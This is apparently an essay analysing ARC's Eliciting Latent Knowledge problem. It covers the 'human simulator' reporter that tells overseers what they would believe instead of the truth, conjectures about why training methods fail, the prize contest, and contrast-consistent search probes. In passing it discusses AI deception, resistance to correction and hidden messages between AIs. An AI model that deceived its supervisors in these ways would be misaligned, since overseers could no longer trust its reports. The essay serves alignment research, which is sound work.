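Below the list, the Alignment Research Center describes a very general strategy for the breaker, looking for cases where you "get what you train for". If the builder proposes to train a model with a loss *L*, the breaker imagines a model that chooses every answer to minimize *L*.

Three counterexamples that appear separately in the record all come from one nearly mechanical procedure. The procedure is to write down the loss, imagine a model that has all the predictor's knowledge and only minimizes the loss, and check whether its answers would be honest. If the loss is disagreement with human labels, the model predicts the labels. If the loss also penalizes inconsistency, the model predicts the labels and then adjusts its answers until they are consistent. If the loss rewards helping a second AI, the model passes on useful information in whatever form is easiest.

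The builder can reply by explaining why training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because a penalty would raise its loss too much, or by showing that the method works even if the model deliberately schemes to lower its loss. An objection that leaves both replies open is weaker than a claim of impossibility, because it doesn't guarantee that some dishonest model minimizes every loss people could think of.

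Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt such a guarantee. It studies provers, who try to convince a weak verifier that something is true. A single prover can work out and say whatever is most convincing, whether or not it is true. If there are two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. To lie, each has to keep to a false story without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they can't do this even with exponential time. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter might be in a similar position if training compares its answers across randomly chosen inputs. It can't know which other inputs matter, so lying consistently might take more work than telling the truth.

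This is only an analogy, and their own counterexample to consistency checks suggests ways a reporter could cheat anyway. But the analogy bears on how far "you get what you train for" holds, since the dishonest minimum of *L* may exist and still be too hard to compute.

### From translation to the human simulator

The objection behind the nine features is several years older than the SmartVault. In the discussion below *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano when a failure story becomes convincing enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Shah was thinking of amplification, which splits up hard tasks. He recalled that people had early on raised the difficult case of translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them.

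The case is awkward because a machine can learn translation from an enormous amount of text, and it isn't obvious how to divide that knowledge into steps that such people could follow. Shah, from memory, dated the example to around 2016, and Christiano remembered discussing it at a workshop that he thought was held that year.

At the time, Christiano hoped that the learning could itself happen inside the tree of small tasks. He later thought that the intermediate results were the main problem. For example, a learner might need summary statistics for each half of its data, which are too large for a model to memorize and take too much computation to reproduce for each question. He told Shah that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without many big changes, but that by early 2018 he thought it needed further fundamental ingredients.

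In June 2020, Christiano (2020) presented a more general version in *Inaccessible Information*. In his example, a model predicts very well what a person called Alice will say next. It might have a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, yet be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" People can train a model to predict what she says because they can check it, but they can't check what she is thinking. Christiano calls this kind of information inaccessible. The meaning of a foreign sentence is also inaccessible to people who don't know the language.

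*My research methodology* retells the argument as a failure story for amplification, debate and their relatives. An AI watches many videos and learns a model of the physical world that also predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer no camera shows. Finding this model took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, so the discovery can't be divided among assistants. Developers who distrust the model and don't use it fall behind their competitors, but those who do use it may choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and amplification gives them no way to find out.

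The earlier versions identify something that people can't reach, but they don't describe what a model trained to reveal it would do instead. The human simulator of 2021 is a specific example of that behavior. It gives us two definite reporters with the same training score, so we can compare the resources each needs, and the inequality follows from that comparison.

Shah thought *Inaccessible Information* made the old objection clearer and more general but was not a fundamentally different argument. Christiano didn't claim a breakthrough either. He replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, and that he saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. He told another commenter that the essay dealt with much the same hard cases as something he had written a year and a half earlier.

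The translation example, inaccessible information and the human simulator are best counted as one objection that became more precise over about five years. Christiano said the delay was partly because so many parts of the proposal might have been broken that no single one got the attention it deserved, and partly because he needed to work through many examples before he was clear about what safety required. Even in this discussion, he doubted that anyone had written up very clean arguments that the original approach must fail.

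### The parts of a conjecture

A researcher who wants to turn the shared structure into a conjecture that people could prove or refute has to specify which methods it covers, what counts as success, what it assumes about the world, and the order of "every" and "some" in the statement.

The class of methods needs a clear boundary, so that anyone can check whether a new proposal belongs to it. "Every method that minimizes a loss computed from the reporter's answers" is a much better definition than "every training method we can think of", which changes whenever somebody has an idea.

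Christiano and colleagues' problem statement provides most of the wording for the success criterion. The trained model must run in about the same time as the original and do about as well at the original task. When asked a question, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A claim that no method meets this criterion does not rule out weaker successes, such as a method that produces a direct translator somewhere inside the best-scoring reporter.

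The assumptions about the world could be the nine features, but they would also have to include some account of what the predictor knows. A breaker who attacks one method can choose a case in which the predictor obviously knows about the theft. Arguments that no method could work tend to rely on stranger predictors, which may not know the answer at all, and a wrong answer isn't a failure if the predictor doesn't know the right one.

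Put together, a complete statement might read like this:

> For every competitive method that selects a reporter by minimizing its error on questions people can label, plus a fixed penalty on its length or running time, there is a world with all nine features in which the selected reporter calls a stolen diamond safe, even though the predictor used the fact of the theft to predict the footage.

A builder who disputes the conjecture can now say exactly which phrase is wrong. A penalty on something other than length or time is outside the class the conjecture covers, so a success with one would not refute it.

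The order of "every" and "some" is easy to get wrong. Let *F(m, w)* mean that method *m* fails in world *w*, and compare two claims:

- Every method has some world that defeats it: for every *m* there is a *w* such that *F(m, w)*.
- One world defeats every method: there is a *w* such that for every *m*, *F(m, w)*.

If every method fails in one particular world, then each method fails in some world, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose there are only two methods, a penalty on length and a penalty on time, and two worlds. In the first world, translation takes a long description but runs fast, and in the second it has a short description but runs slowly. The length penalty fails only in the first world and the time penalty only in the second, so a developer who knew which world was real could pick the method that works there.

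Both orders appear in the writing of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC announced that it could describe a failing case for every strategy it had thought of, which allows each strategy to have a different failing case. Christiano and colleagues hoped that their research would end either in a solution that works on paper or in a single test case that defeats all the algorithms they could think of. The second of these outcomes has the stronger order. The list of nine features is a step from the weaker order towards the stronger.

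The weaker claim is enough to reject every method under the worst-case standard, but the stronger one matters to anyone who hopes to rely on several methods at once. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to make a powerful AI safe with very little preparation, they would train many reporters, using different penalties and data, and treat a plan as a problem if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails probably gives the answer a person would believe, so even a single alarm deserves attention. The researchers add that this reasoning would fail if anyone trained a reporter to raise alarms, or simply to differ from the others.

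Such a group of reporters is itself a method, which brings the two claims closer together. If only missed tampering counts as failure, a group of ten reporters fails in a world only if all ten fail there. So if every method, including a group, has a world that defeats it, then some world defeats the group of ten and therefore each of its members. The same argument works for any short list. A very long list may break the rule about being competitive, because ten thousand reporters may use far too much computation, and the argument doesn't work at all for an infinite list.

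Taken literally, though, the claim about one world is usually false. In any completely specified world that has a fast enough direct translator, a method with that translator built in succeeds by outputting it. Computer scientists face the same difficulty in calling a single instance of a problem hard, because some program has the answer stored in it. One remedy is to exclude methods with the details of the world built in. The other is to let "one world" mean a description that fits a great many predictors. The nine features are such a description, since they specify how large and how different the nets are but not which nets they are. The conjecture then also has to specify whether a method fails for some of those predictors or for most of them.

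### Four conjectures about ELK

The record and the inequality suggest at least four conjectures, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Conjecture | Methods it rules out | Main reason to believe it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only training can't separate the reporters | Any that judge a reporter only by its answers | Reporters with the same answers get the same loss | Affordable training in which only honest answers score well |
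| No cost-based regularizer can separate them | Also those that penalize length, running time and similar costs | The human model stays the same size while the predictor grows | A penalty and a set of questions that keep honesty cheaper at every size |
| Nobody can tell the two mechanisms apart efficiently | Also those that examine how a reporter arrives at its answers | ARC had only vague ideas for how to do it | An efficient test that works for any predictor |
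| Worst-case ELK is impossible | Every competitive method | Every strategy ARC had considered by early 2022 had a failing case | One method that works in every plausible test case |

Each conjecture covers all the methods covered by the one before it, and more. A method that judges only answers is a cost-based method with the penalty set to zero, and measuring a reporter's cost is a crude way of examining its mechanism. A behaviour-only method that worked would therefore refute all four conjectures, while an efficient test for mechanisms that solved ELK would refute only the two strongest. The step to the strongest conjecture fits this pattern least well, because a method might solve ELK without comparing mechanisms.

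The conjecture about behaviour is nearly a theorem, because identical answers get identical losses. The open question is whether people must always end up with a training set on which the two reporters agree. They could avoid this if they had the resources to produce labels that the best human simulator gets wrong. The argument that they can't depends on science needing more computation than gradient descent. The Alignment Research Center only suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure. It acknowledged that it might be surprised, most plausibly by a way of using the AI to help compute the loss that makes cheating too difficult.

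Confidence in the conjecture about costs went down as the work progressed. The first impression of Christiano and colleagues was that the "hard core" of ELK lay in finding any loss at all that prefers the direct translator. By the end of 2021 several of their techniques seemed to deal with the simplest version of the counterexample. One of these starts from the observation that a translator is also a source of information about the predictor. If people already know the human model, then a description of how it relates to the predictor reveals a good deal about the predictor too. The parameters of an honest reporter could then do double duty, and the right comparison would be between two totals:

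length of (predictor + direct translator) against length of (predictor + human simulator).

The translator may be longer than the other reporter and still have a shorter description when paired with the predictor. Penalizing the length of the pair works best when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they think is the typical case. It fails when the predictor has a short description, because little is left to compress, and the sixth feature on the list describes such a predictor. Anyone who states the conjecture about penalties therefore has to specify whether a penalty may apply to the pair. If it may, knowing which reporter is longer is not enough to tell which one the penalty favors.

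The conjecture about mechanisms starts from a different observation. A direct translator's answers are consistent because of the predictor's structure, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about using this difference than about any other approach, but admitted that they couldn't yet define a "reason" for consistency. A conjecture that no efficient test can detect the difference is vague for the same reason.

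Finally, there was little direct support for the claim that worst-case ELK is impossible. Christiano put the chance that it can be solved at perhaps 50%, though he noted that his coauthors had different views. In *My research methodology*, he gave odds of 25–50% for finding a strategy for the whole alignment problem that has no plausible failure story. If no such strategy exists, he thought researchers would have a good chance of explaining why, since most problems in theoretical computer science end either in a solution or in a clear picture of the difficulty. These are one person's guesses, which he said were based largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Still, Christiano had collected most of the counterexamples and didn't think they settled the question.

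### How complex may an honest reporter be?

The strongest conjecture would be easy to prove if the breaker could assume that translation is arbitrarily hard. If reading one fact out of the predictor took a million times as much computation as running the predictor, no competitive method could include an honest reporter, and ELK would be intractable for an uninteresting reason. Researchers have disagreed about whether a test case may assume that translation is this hard.

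Part of the disagreement came from the word "arbitrarily". The third feature on the list is that translation can take arbitrarily much computation, which can be read as arbitrarily more than the predictor uses. ARC's position was that the computation needed for translation may grow without limit as the predictor grows, but that it isn't clear whether it can outgrow the predictor's. For example, translation might always take 0.1% as much computation as the predictor. Training the two together could then take little more work than training the predictor alone.

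With the invented numbers from earlier, this would keep the extra computation for honesty small without making training select it. If the predictor does ten operations per node for each question, translation at 0.01 operations per node adds 0.1% to the total at any size. But at 10¹³ nodes, simulation takes a hundredth of the computation that translation does, so a time penalty still selects the simulator. Limiting the relative amount of computation for translation removes the uninteresting proof of impossibility but does not change the inequality.

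One argument for such a limit depends on what "knowing" means. Suppose a predictor counts as knowing a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and gets a lower loss by doing so. Then some part of its computation must depend on the fact. An honest reporter has to locate that part and express the result in human terms, so there is some hope that the reporter need be no more complex than that part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model. Nobody has proved this, and the argument fails under a looser definition of knowledge.

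It also matters whether complexity means running time or description length. The sixth feature is that the predictor has a very short description, while the first allows the translation's description to be very long, so the breaker can make the translator longer than the predictor by any amount. Christiano and colleagues describe the worst cases for ELK as those in which identifying the human concepts is more complex than the original predictor. A limit on the translator's running time is compatible with this, but a similar limit on its length would rule out part of the list.

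The other question was what to do if somebody found a test case in which success is impossible. One option is to leave such cases out and ask only for a method that works wherever any method could. ARC preferred to revise the problem statement explicitly, and knew of no case that seemed impossible. The other person in the exchange only wanted an argument that translation can't be arbitrarily complex. How to handle impossible cases still matters for anyone who conjectures that worst-case ELK is impossible. If researchers left them out, a world in which every method fails would stop counting as a case of ELK as soon as somebody found it.

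## Telling a genuine obstruction from a coincidental pattern

A conjecture drawn from a record of failures will fit that record, because somebody wrote it to fit. To find out whether the failures have a common cause, a researcher has to ask questions whose answers could count against the conjecture:

- Does failure follow from a property that every method in the class has?
- Does the conjecture predict the failure of proposals that nobody used to form it?
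- Can all its assumptions hold in one world?
- If you drop one assumption, which method starts to work?
- Would the same argument also "refute" methods that do work?

For ELK the answers are mixed, and they favour some of the four conjectures much more than others.

### A property the methods share

The conjecture about behaviour-only training does best here, because reporters that give the same answers get the same loss regardless of who proposed the training method. The contest results also show a shared property among methods that require more than correct answers, though it is harder to see.

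The Alignment Research Center answered each of the contestants' ideas with a modified human simulator. Some contestants rewarded answers that vary with the predictor's state, since the direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft and the human simulator doesn't. A modified simulator can vary its answers by treating that state as a random number and using it to pick among the worlds that a person would think consistent with the footage. Others penalized any reporter that could easily be converted into a predictor of human behaviour. A simulator can avoid the penalty by scrambling its own program, so that converting it takes more work than building such a predictor from scratch. Others removed parts of the input at random, but a simulator can still make its best guess when input is missing.

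The argument was the same each time. If simulating people is much cheaper than translating, then simulating people with a small addition is cheaper too. Let the addition cost *d*. Training still prefers the bad reporter whenever

*R(S)* + *d* < *R(T)*.

In the invented example from earlier, a predictor with 10¹³ nodes takes 10¹¹ operations to translate and 10⁹ to bypass by simulation. The addition can therefore take up to 99 times as much computation as the simulation before the total exceeds that of translation. At 10¹¹ nodes, translation and simulation take the same number of operations, so any addition would exceed the limit.

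Failures of this kind don't depend on who looked for them. As long as the gap remains, any other demand will fail too if the difficulty it adds for the simulator is smaller than the gap, so a builder can stop trying such demands. The builder needs a demand that gets harder for the simulator to meet as the predictor grows.

Some of the prize-winning entries may have found one. Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, with restrictions on hidden messages, might make *d* very large, and ARC had to assume that it sometimes wouldn't. Other contestants proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still answer questions but no longer reveal what people would see. The compressor could cheat by encoding the human simulator's probabilities over possible worlds, but the naive way to do this requires enumerating every possible world. ARC was unsure whether the cheat could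 be done with a feasible amount of computation, and conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". The shared property therefore explains many of the failures, but not some of the most interesting ones.

### The contest as a prediction

The 2022 contest was a fairly good test on new proposals because the Alignment Research Center published its list of features before contestants submitted their proposals. A strategy won if the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. If the listed features captured the whole obstruction, they should have been enough to defeat every submission.

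The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of the 197 proposals and honourable mentions of $1,000 each to another 24. By the Center's own measure, the list was therefore insufficient for 32 proposals, or about one in six.

But ARC also found a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the entries. The bad reporter was usually the human simulator again, with some new ability. The prediction that ARC would find a failing case for new proposals therefore held up well, but the prediction that a world with the listed features would be enough to defeat them failed. This supports the weaker claim that for every method there is some world where it fails. Anyone who hopes to find a single world that defeats every method needs a longer or different list of features.

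The contest did not refute the complete statement given earlier, about fixed penalties on a reporter's length or running time. But it hardly tested that statement, because none of the prize-winning families consists of such a penalty alone.

The size of the prizes is also somewhat informative. ARC had offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break. The largest prize it gave was $20,000, and it said that most entries explored approaches it had also considered. Perhaps ARC had already covered most of the good ideas, but contestants might also have come up with the same ideas because they had just read ARC's account of the problem.

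ARC warned against reading too much into its verdicts. It had made many fuzzy judgment calls, its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it expected that it had made mistakes it had no time to correct. A proposal without a prize might still be valuable. Under the rules, ARC could respond to an early entry by posting a counterexample that later entries had to handle, so the list could grow during the contest. ARC also wouldn't pay one contestant separately for each good proposal, so the number of prizes may understate how many proposals avoided every counterexample on the list. The figure of 32 is best taken as a rough sign that the list was incomplete.

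### What a run of failures is worth

It is tempting to treat 197 failures as overwhelming evidence of an obstruction. A simple model shows when that would be right. Suppose that if there is an obstruction, every proposal fails, and that if there is none, each proposal still fails with probability *q*, because most ideas for hard problems don't work. By Bayes' rule, *n* independent failures multiply the odds in favour of an obstruction by

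1 / *qⁿ*.

| Independent failures | Factor if 90% would fail anyway | Factor if 99% would fail anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | about 1 billion | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.06 |

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt fails even if there is no obstruction. If someone starts at even odds, ten independent failures raise the probability of an obstruction to about 74% when *q* is 0.9, but only to about 53% when *q* is 0.99. Nobody has measured *q*. When only a few people have worked on a problem for a short time, it isn't obvious that even one idea in a hundred should succeed.

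The contest entries were far from independent. The Alignment Research Center credits contestants under six main strategies, and 16 of its 29 credits are for training a reporter that is useful to another AI, while two strategies have one credit each. If one counterexample defeats all sixteen versions of an idea, the other fifteen failures add little evidence beyond the first. Ten is an illustrative count of distinct ideas, and six would be defensible.

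Mistakes by the breaker weaken the evidence further. Suppose that, without an obstruction, 90% of proposals fail and the breaker wrongly convinces people that half of the rest fail too. Then 95% appear to fail, and ten apparent failures in a row favor an obstruction by a factor of only 1.7.

A third possibility is that a solution exists but is very hard to find. Suppose there is no obstruction, and that *q* is initially equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. After ten failures, 0.99 is about 2.6 times as likely as 0.9. A run of failures is therefore evidence that solutions are rare as well as evidence that none exists, and more failures of the same sort will do little to show which is true. That requires an explanation of why the proposals fail.

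A proposal's failure is stronger evidence for the conjecture if the conjecture predicts how the proposal will fail. Suppose someone writes down, before seeing a proposal, which bad reporter will defeat it and which assumptions that will require. A correct prediction then supports the conjecture to the extent that other explanations made the result less likely. But if the breaker uses the human simulator out of habit, we would expect the same result from habit alone.

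### How a false pattern can arise

ARC wrote the problem, acted as the breaker and judged the contest. A proposal failed if ARC could describe a test case in which it failed, so the recorded failures reflect what one small group found plausible. Christiano told Shah that he treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, and that his bar is therefore pretty low. A low bar makes sense for deciding whether to trust a method with something important, but it raises *q*, because a breaker with a low bar will reject more proposals whether or not there is an obstruction.

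The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also influenced what the contestants tried. Its call for entries said that it was most interested in approaches that look inside the model, and that it would hold clever ways of penalizing behaviour to a higher bar. It advised people not to worry about predictors that had learned some form of optimization beyond ordinary inference. It also invited rough outlines and planned to tell people whether their ideas might qualify. This was sensible for a contest partly meant to teach people how ARC thinks, but it led contestants to search in the same area. ARC said afterwards that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. That convergence would be better evidence that few good ideas exist if the contestants had started from different places.

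The essay *elk shaving* makes this complaint more bluntly. It calls the 2021 account of ELK an incredibly narrow slice of the possible reasoning, and suggests that the elaborate game is exciting because it lets people feel they are making progress. The essay doesn't show that any particular counterexample is wrong, but it raises the possibility that the counterexamples are similar because of the game.

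The failures may also look alike because everybody describes them using Bayes nets. A human simulator is easy to describe in a Bayes net, where the footage has its own nodes and the human net has a definite size, so it is the obvious way for a reporter to fail. However, Christiano and colleagues had found similar failures in their other simple test cases. They would also find it weird if a reporter worked for realistic predictors but failed for a Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net seems to force a reporter to lie. They expect the messiness of a real AI to make honesty harder, if it makes any difference.

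This is a good reason to reject a method that fails on Bayes nets, but a weaker reason to believe in an obstruction, because the same team chose the other test cases. A real predictor might also have useful structure that all the simple test cases lack. Christiano has said that he knows of no alignment scheme that relies on a model's complexity to work, so this possibility is less of a concern for existing schemes than for ones nobody has thought of.

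The worst-case standard adds a problem similar to overfitting in statistics. A breaker who may add an assumption for every new proposal can defend the claim "every method fails" for a long time, just as a curve with enough free parameters can pass through any set of points. Each assumption also narrows the set of worlds in which the claim holds. One rough check is to compare how fast the number of assumptions grows with how fast the number of proposed methods grows. If every new method requires a new assumption, the conjecture has explained very little. The contest results look better by this check, because one new assumption often defeated many entries, but the entries were also similar to one another, which weakens the evidence.

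### Fitting the assumptions into one world

Several of the nine features involve a quantity that can be "arbitrarily" large. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how translation could keep getting more complex by imagining a predictor that reasons about ever lower levels of physics. To say how many people are in the room, the translator must work from rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. The researchers acknowledge that this example has a limit, because the physical world has only finite complexity, but suggest that other kinds of mismatch might add complexity beyond it.

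A ceiling on the complexity of translation would refute a conjecture that it grows without limit. A time penalty might still favour the human simulator in practice, because translation only has to take more computation than simulation. If translation could never take more than 10⁸ operations and simulation always took 10⁹, the penalty would always favour the honest reporter. If the ceiling were 10¹², the penalty could fail for any predictor large enough that translation took more operations than simulation. The breaker needs a reason to expect a high ceiling, and the physics example doesn't provide one.

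The contest produced another tension, between two counterexamples that seem to require different predictors. To defeat proposals that tie each answer to a fixed part of the predictor, the Alignment Research Center assumed a predictor that stores facts in no predictable place. The other counterexample involves a huge predictor with a short description. The usual example is a simulation of physics, where a fixed part of the predictor may well correspond to a fixed region of space and time.

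These features may be compatible. The call for entries gives a few simple, very widely applicable heuristics as a second example of a short description. A predictor built on those heuristics might well store its facts in an unpredictable order, but somebody would have to construct the case to be sure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advised anyone proposing a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case with all the listed features. A fully worked case would show that the features are consistent, whether or not the regularizer succeeded in it. None of the main families of entries that ARC describes was an attempt to show that the features conflict.

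### Dropping one assumption at a time

If an obstruction depends on an assumption, some method should start to work once we drop that assumption. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who examined several regularizers in detail, gives two examples.

The counterexample to the time penalty works only if the training questions are easy. If they are hard enough, the direct translator could save enough inference to be the better choice, even for a very large predictor.

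Hubinger agreed with ARC that favoring speed was the most promising approach and that it was fragile. For it to work, direct translation has to improve the answers more per unit of computation than every shortcut the reporter could learn, not only simulation.

The second example is a penalty that measures how much of the predictor a reporter really uses. Let *c* count the logic gates in the smallest circuit for a computation, and let *M* be the predictor. For a reporter *r*, let *Mᵣ* be the smallest predictor that would still let *r* answer the training questions correctly. The new penalty is roughly

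*c(r)* + *c(M)* − *c(Mᵣ)*.

The last two terms are the size of the part of the predictor that the reporter could do without. The direct translator reads its answers from the predictor's own reasoning. If the translator is larger than the predictor, as Hubinger assumes in this part of the analysis, it needs the whole predictor and these terms cancel. The human simulator needs only the part that models people, *H*. The honest reporter therefore wins if

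*c(T)* < *c(S)* + *c(M)* − *c(H)*,

whereas an ordinary penalty on circuit size would require *c(T)* < *c(S)*.

As a made-up example, suppose the predictor has 100 billion gates, including 5 billion for its model of people, while the human simulator has 20 billion and the direct translator has 110 billion. An ordinary size penalty strongly favors the simulator. Under the new penalty, the translator scores 110 and the simulator scores 20 + 100 − 5 = 115, so the penalty favors the translator, which answers honestly. If the translator had 130 billion gates, the new penalty would favor the simulator too.

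This penalty also deals with the reporter that memorizes its predictor and outputs nonsense when given a different one. Checking one more gate of the predictor adds one gate to both the reporter and the smallest predictor that passes the check. These additions cancel in the formula, so checking gives the reporter no advantage. A more efficient check might use a few gates to verify many, and Hubinger couldn't completely rule that out, though such a check would have to meet some demanding conditions.

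The result shows fairly well where the difficulty remains. The new penalty fails if translation takes a much larger circuit than the predictor, or if a check exists that takes little computation. Anyone conjecturing that no regularizer based on computation can work has to assume one of these conditions or find another way that training could favor the simulator. The translator being larger than the simulator is not enough to support the conjecture.

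### Proving too much

An argument is flawed if it implies that methods which clearly work must fail. For example, an image classifier can correctly label photographs that were not in its training set, even though a program that memorizes the training labels and outputs nonsense for everything else has an equally low training loss. If the existence of such a program were enough to show that training fails, it would also show that no classifier works.

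The first ELK counterexample has the same form, in that a bad reporter gets the same score as a good one. This is enough under the worst-case standard, but it isn't evidence that training will find the bad reporter. The argument from complexity does better on this test. A program that memorizes labels gets longer with every photograph, so a length penalty tends to reject it. The human simulator, however, stays the same size as the predictor grows. Under this argument, honest reporters can still win when the predictor is small.

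Shah noticed that the research game could also prove too much. His main worry about AI was that people can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how those patterns will work in new circumstances, and he thought a breaker could raise this against any algorithm. In his template, the model learns a heuristic that works in every circumstance its developers considered but fails in one they didn't. Human thinking has this weakness too, since people have to relearn a great deal when their circumstances change.

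Christiano said he starts from roughly this story, but then wants to know what about the heuristic and the circumstance leads to disaster. He adds details until he either finds a contradiction or feels convinced that somebody could fill in the rest. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he stops after a limited number of steps, and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion.

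Shah didn't object to this, but said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions and so couldn't apply the method himself. This matters for anyone using the failures as data, because if two competent breakers would disagree about which stories are concrete enough, the pattern depends partly on who judged them.

### How the researchers read the failures

At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues leaned towards the view that they might be facing only "a slew of technical difficulties with particular approaches", rather than the single "hard core" they had first suspected. They saw little reason yet to think they were stuck. Christiano gave roughly a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is solvable, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. The three also didn't know whether mismatched concepts made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining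 difficulty of ELK.

The contest gives this reading some support, because some proposals failed for reasons other than a human simulator that takes little compute. Some contestants wanted to train the reporter in realistic simulations where people know the true answers. The Alignment Research Center's main objection was a separate but serious problem, that building a wide enough range of such simulations is prohibitively difficult.

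In his essay on method, Christiano called an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that researchers ought to be able to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing pessimist about alignment, found this description bizarre, because he and Christiano agreed that such behavior was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He argued that nobody could write down a concrete method that avoids it, so calling it strange would mislead newcomers about how hard the problem is.

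Another commenter compared this to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but it is still a safe bet that a finished bridge will stand. Someone replied that the comparison only works if somebody can sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do that for alignment. Christiano said his intuition was closer to one about insecure software. Insecure code may well be the default, but if a program he wrote is searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he feels he must have made an avoidable mistake.

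The two positions are largely compatible. Failure can be the default and still be avoidable, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that the research problem might be solvable. In the model above, believing that failure is the default means assigning a high *q*. Someone who believes this should expect most proposals to fail, and so should learn little about impossibility when they do. The belief is a reason to be pessimistic about the next proposal, but not a reason to think that no proposal could work.

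*elk shaving* quotes a later, harsher verdict from Yudkowsky, that Christiano's complicated schemes "have no chance of working in real life" before the AI company DeepMind destroys the world. He is predicting which will happen first, so he could be right even if ELK has a solution on paper.

Christiano later had to judge someone else's proposed obstruction. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that alignment plans overlook a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. The researcher John Wentworth defended this kind of reasoning. He wrote that people usually see similar bottlenecks recur, so they should look across many strategies for a statement that unifies those bottlenecks, and mostly ignore strategies that don't address it. Another participant worried that people could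 then spend arbitrarily long trying to define a part of the problem that doesn't exist.

Christiano replied that he would probably have agreed if people had examined many plausible approaches, convinced themselves that those approaches fail, and introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. But he said that existing strategies already failed for more basic and concrete reasons. There were no examples of a strategy that overcame those problems and then failed in the way Soares described, so he didn't believe that anyone had abstracted the idea from a pattern of failures.

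ELK meets this standard better than the sharp left turn did, because its record contains specific proposals and a specific bad reporter. Even so, Christiano didn't treat the record as a reason to stop. He said in the same discussion that ARC was sceptical of using simple regularizers to solve ELK, partly because a model might learn to run its own search, which training would then have to align as well. But ARC was still writing down concrete algorithms meant to solve ELK and looking for cases where they did the wrong thing.

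## Looking for the predicted failure in trained models

All the predictors in the record are imaginary, but researchers can also train real models and look for the human simulator in them. Finding an honest model wouldn't refute a worst-case conjecture, which is only that some plausible predictor would lead to dishonest answers. If a model fails in the way the breaker described, that doesn't prove the conjecture, but it shows that the failure can happen in a real model.

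The prediction concerns questions that the supervisor, the person or system that provides the training labels, gets wrong. A direct translator answers these questions correctly, while a human simulator repeats the supervisor's error. A test needs true answers that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, and a model with information its supervisor lacks. These conditions are hard to combine when the supervisors are people, because somebody has to know the true answers to score the model. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the mistaken human, such as a small model, an invented character or a reward rule with a known flaw.

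Suppose the supervisor labels a fraction *s* of some yes-no questions correctly. The trained model agrees with a fraction *c* of the correct labels and repeats a fraction *e* of the errors. Then

accuracy = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)

agreement with the supervisor = *sc* + (1 − *s*)*e*.

A perfect human simulator has *c* = *e* = 1, so it is exactly as accurate as its supervisor. A perfect direct translator has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0. Between these extremes, a model might agree with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and repeat 40% of the errors. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, this model is right 84.5% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 78.5% of the time. Accuracy exceeds agreement exactly when the model repeats fewer than half of the errors. Random guessing gives an *e* of one half, so a value near one half is hard to interpret without separate evidence that the model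 knows the answers.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

A reporter can't copy a supervisor's errors if it has no supervisor. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes each yes-no question, writes one version with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and runs a language model on both. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate the probability that each version is true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the loss for the question is

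[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to lead the models into further mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried answers that the output no longer gave.

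The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 0 or 1, and take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. The feature could be the truth, or it could be what a character called Alice thinks.

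The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt described her as an expert whom everybody copies. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

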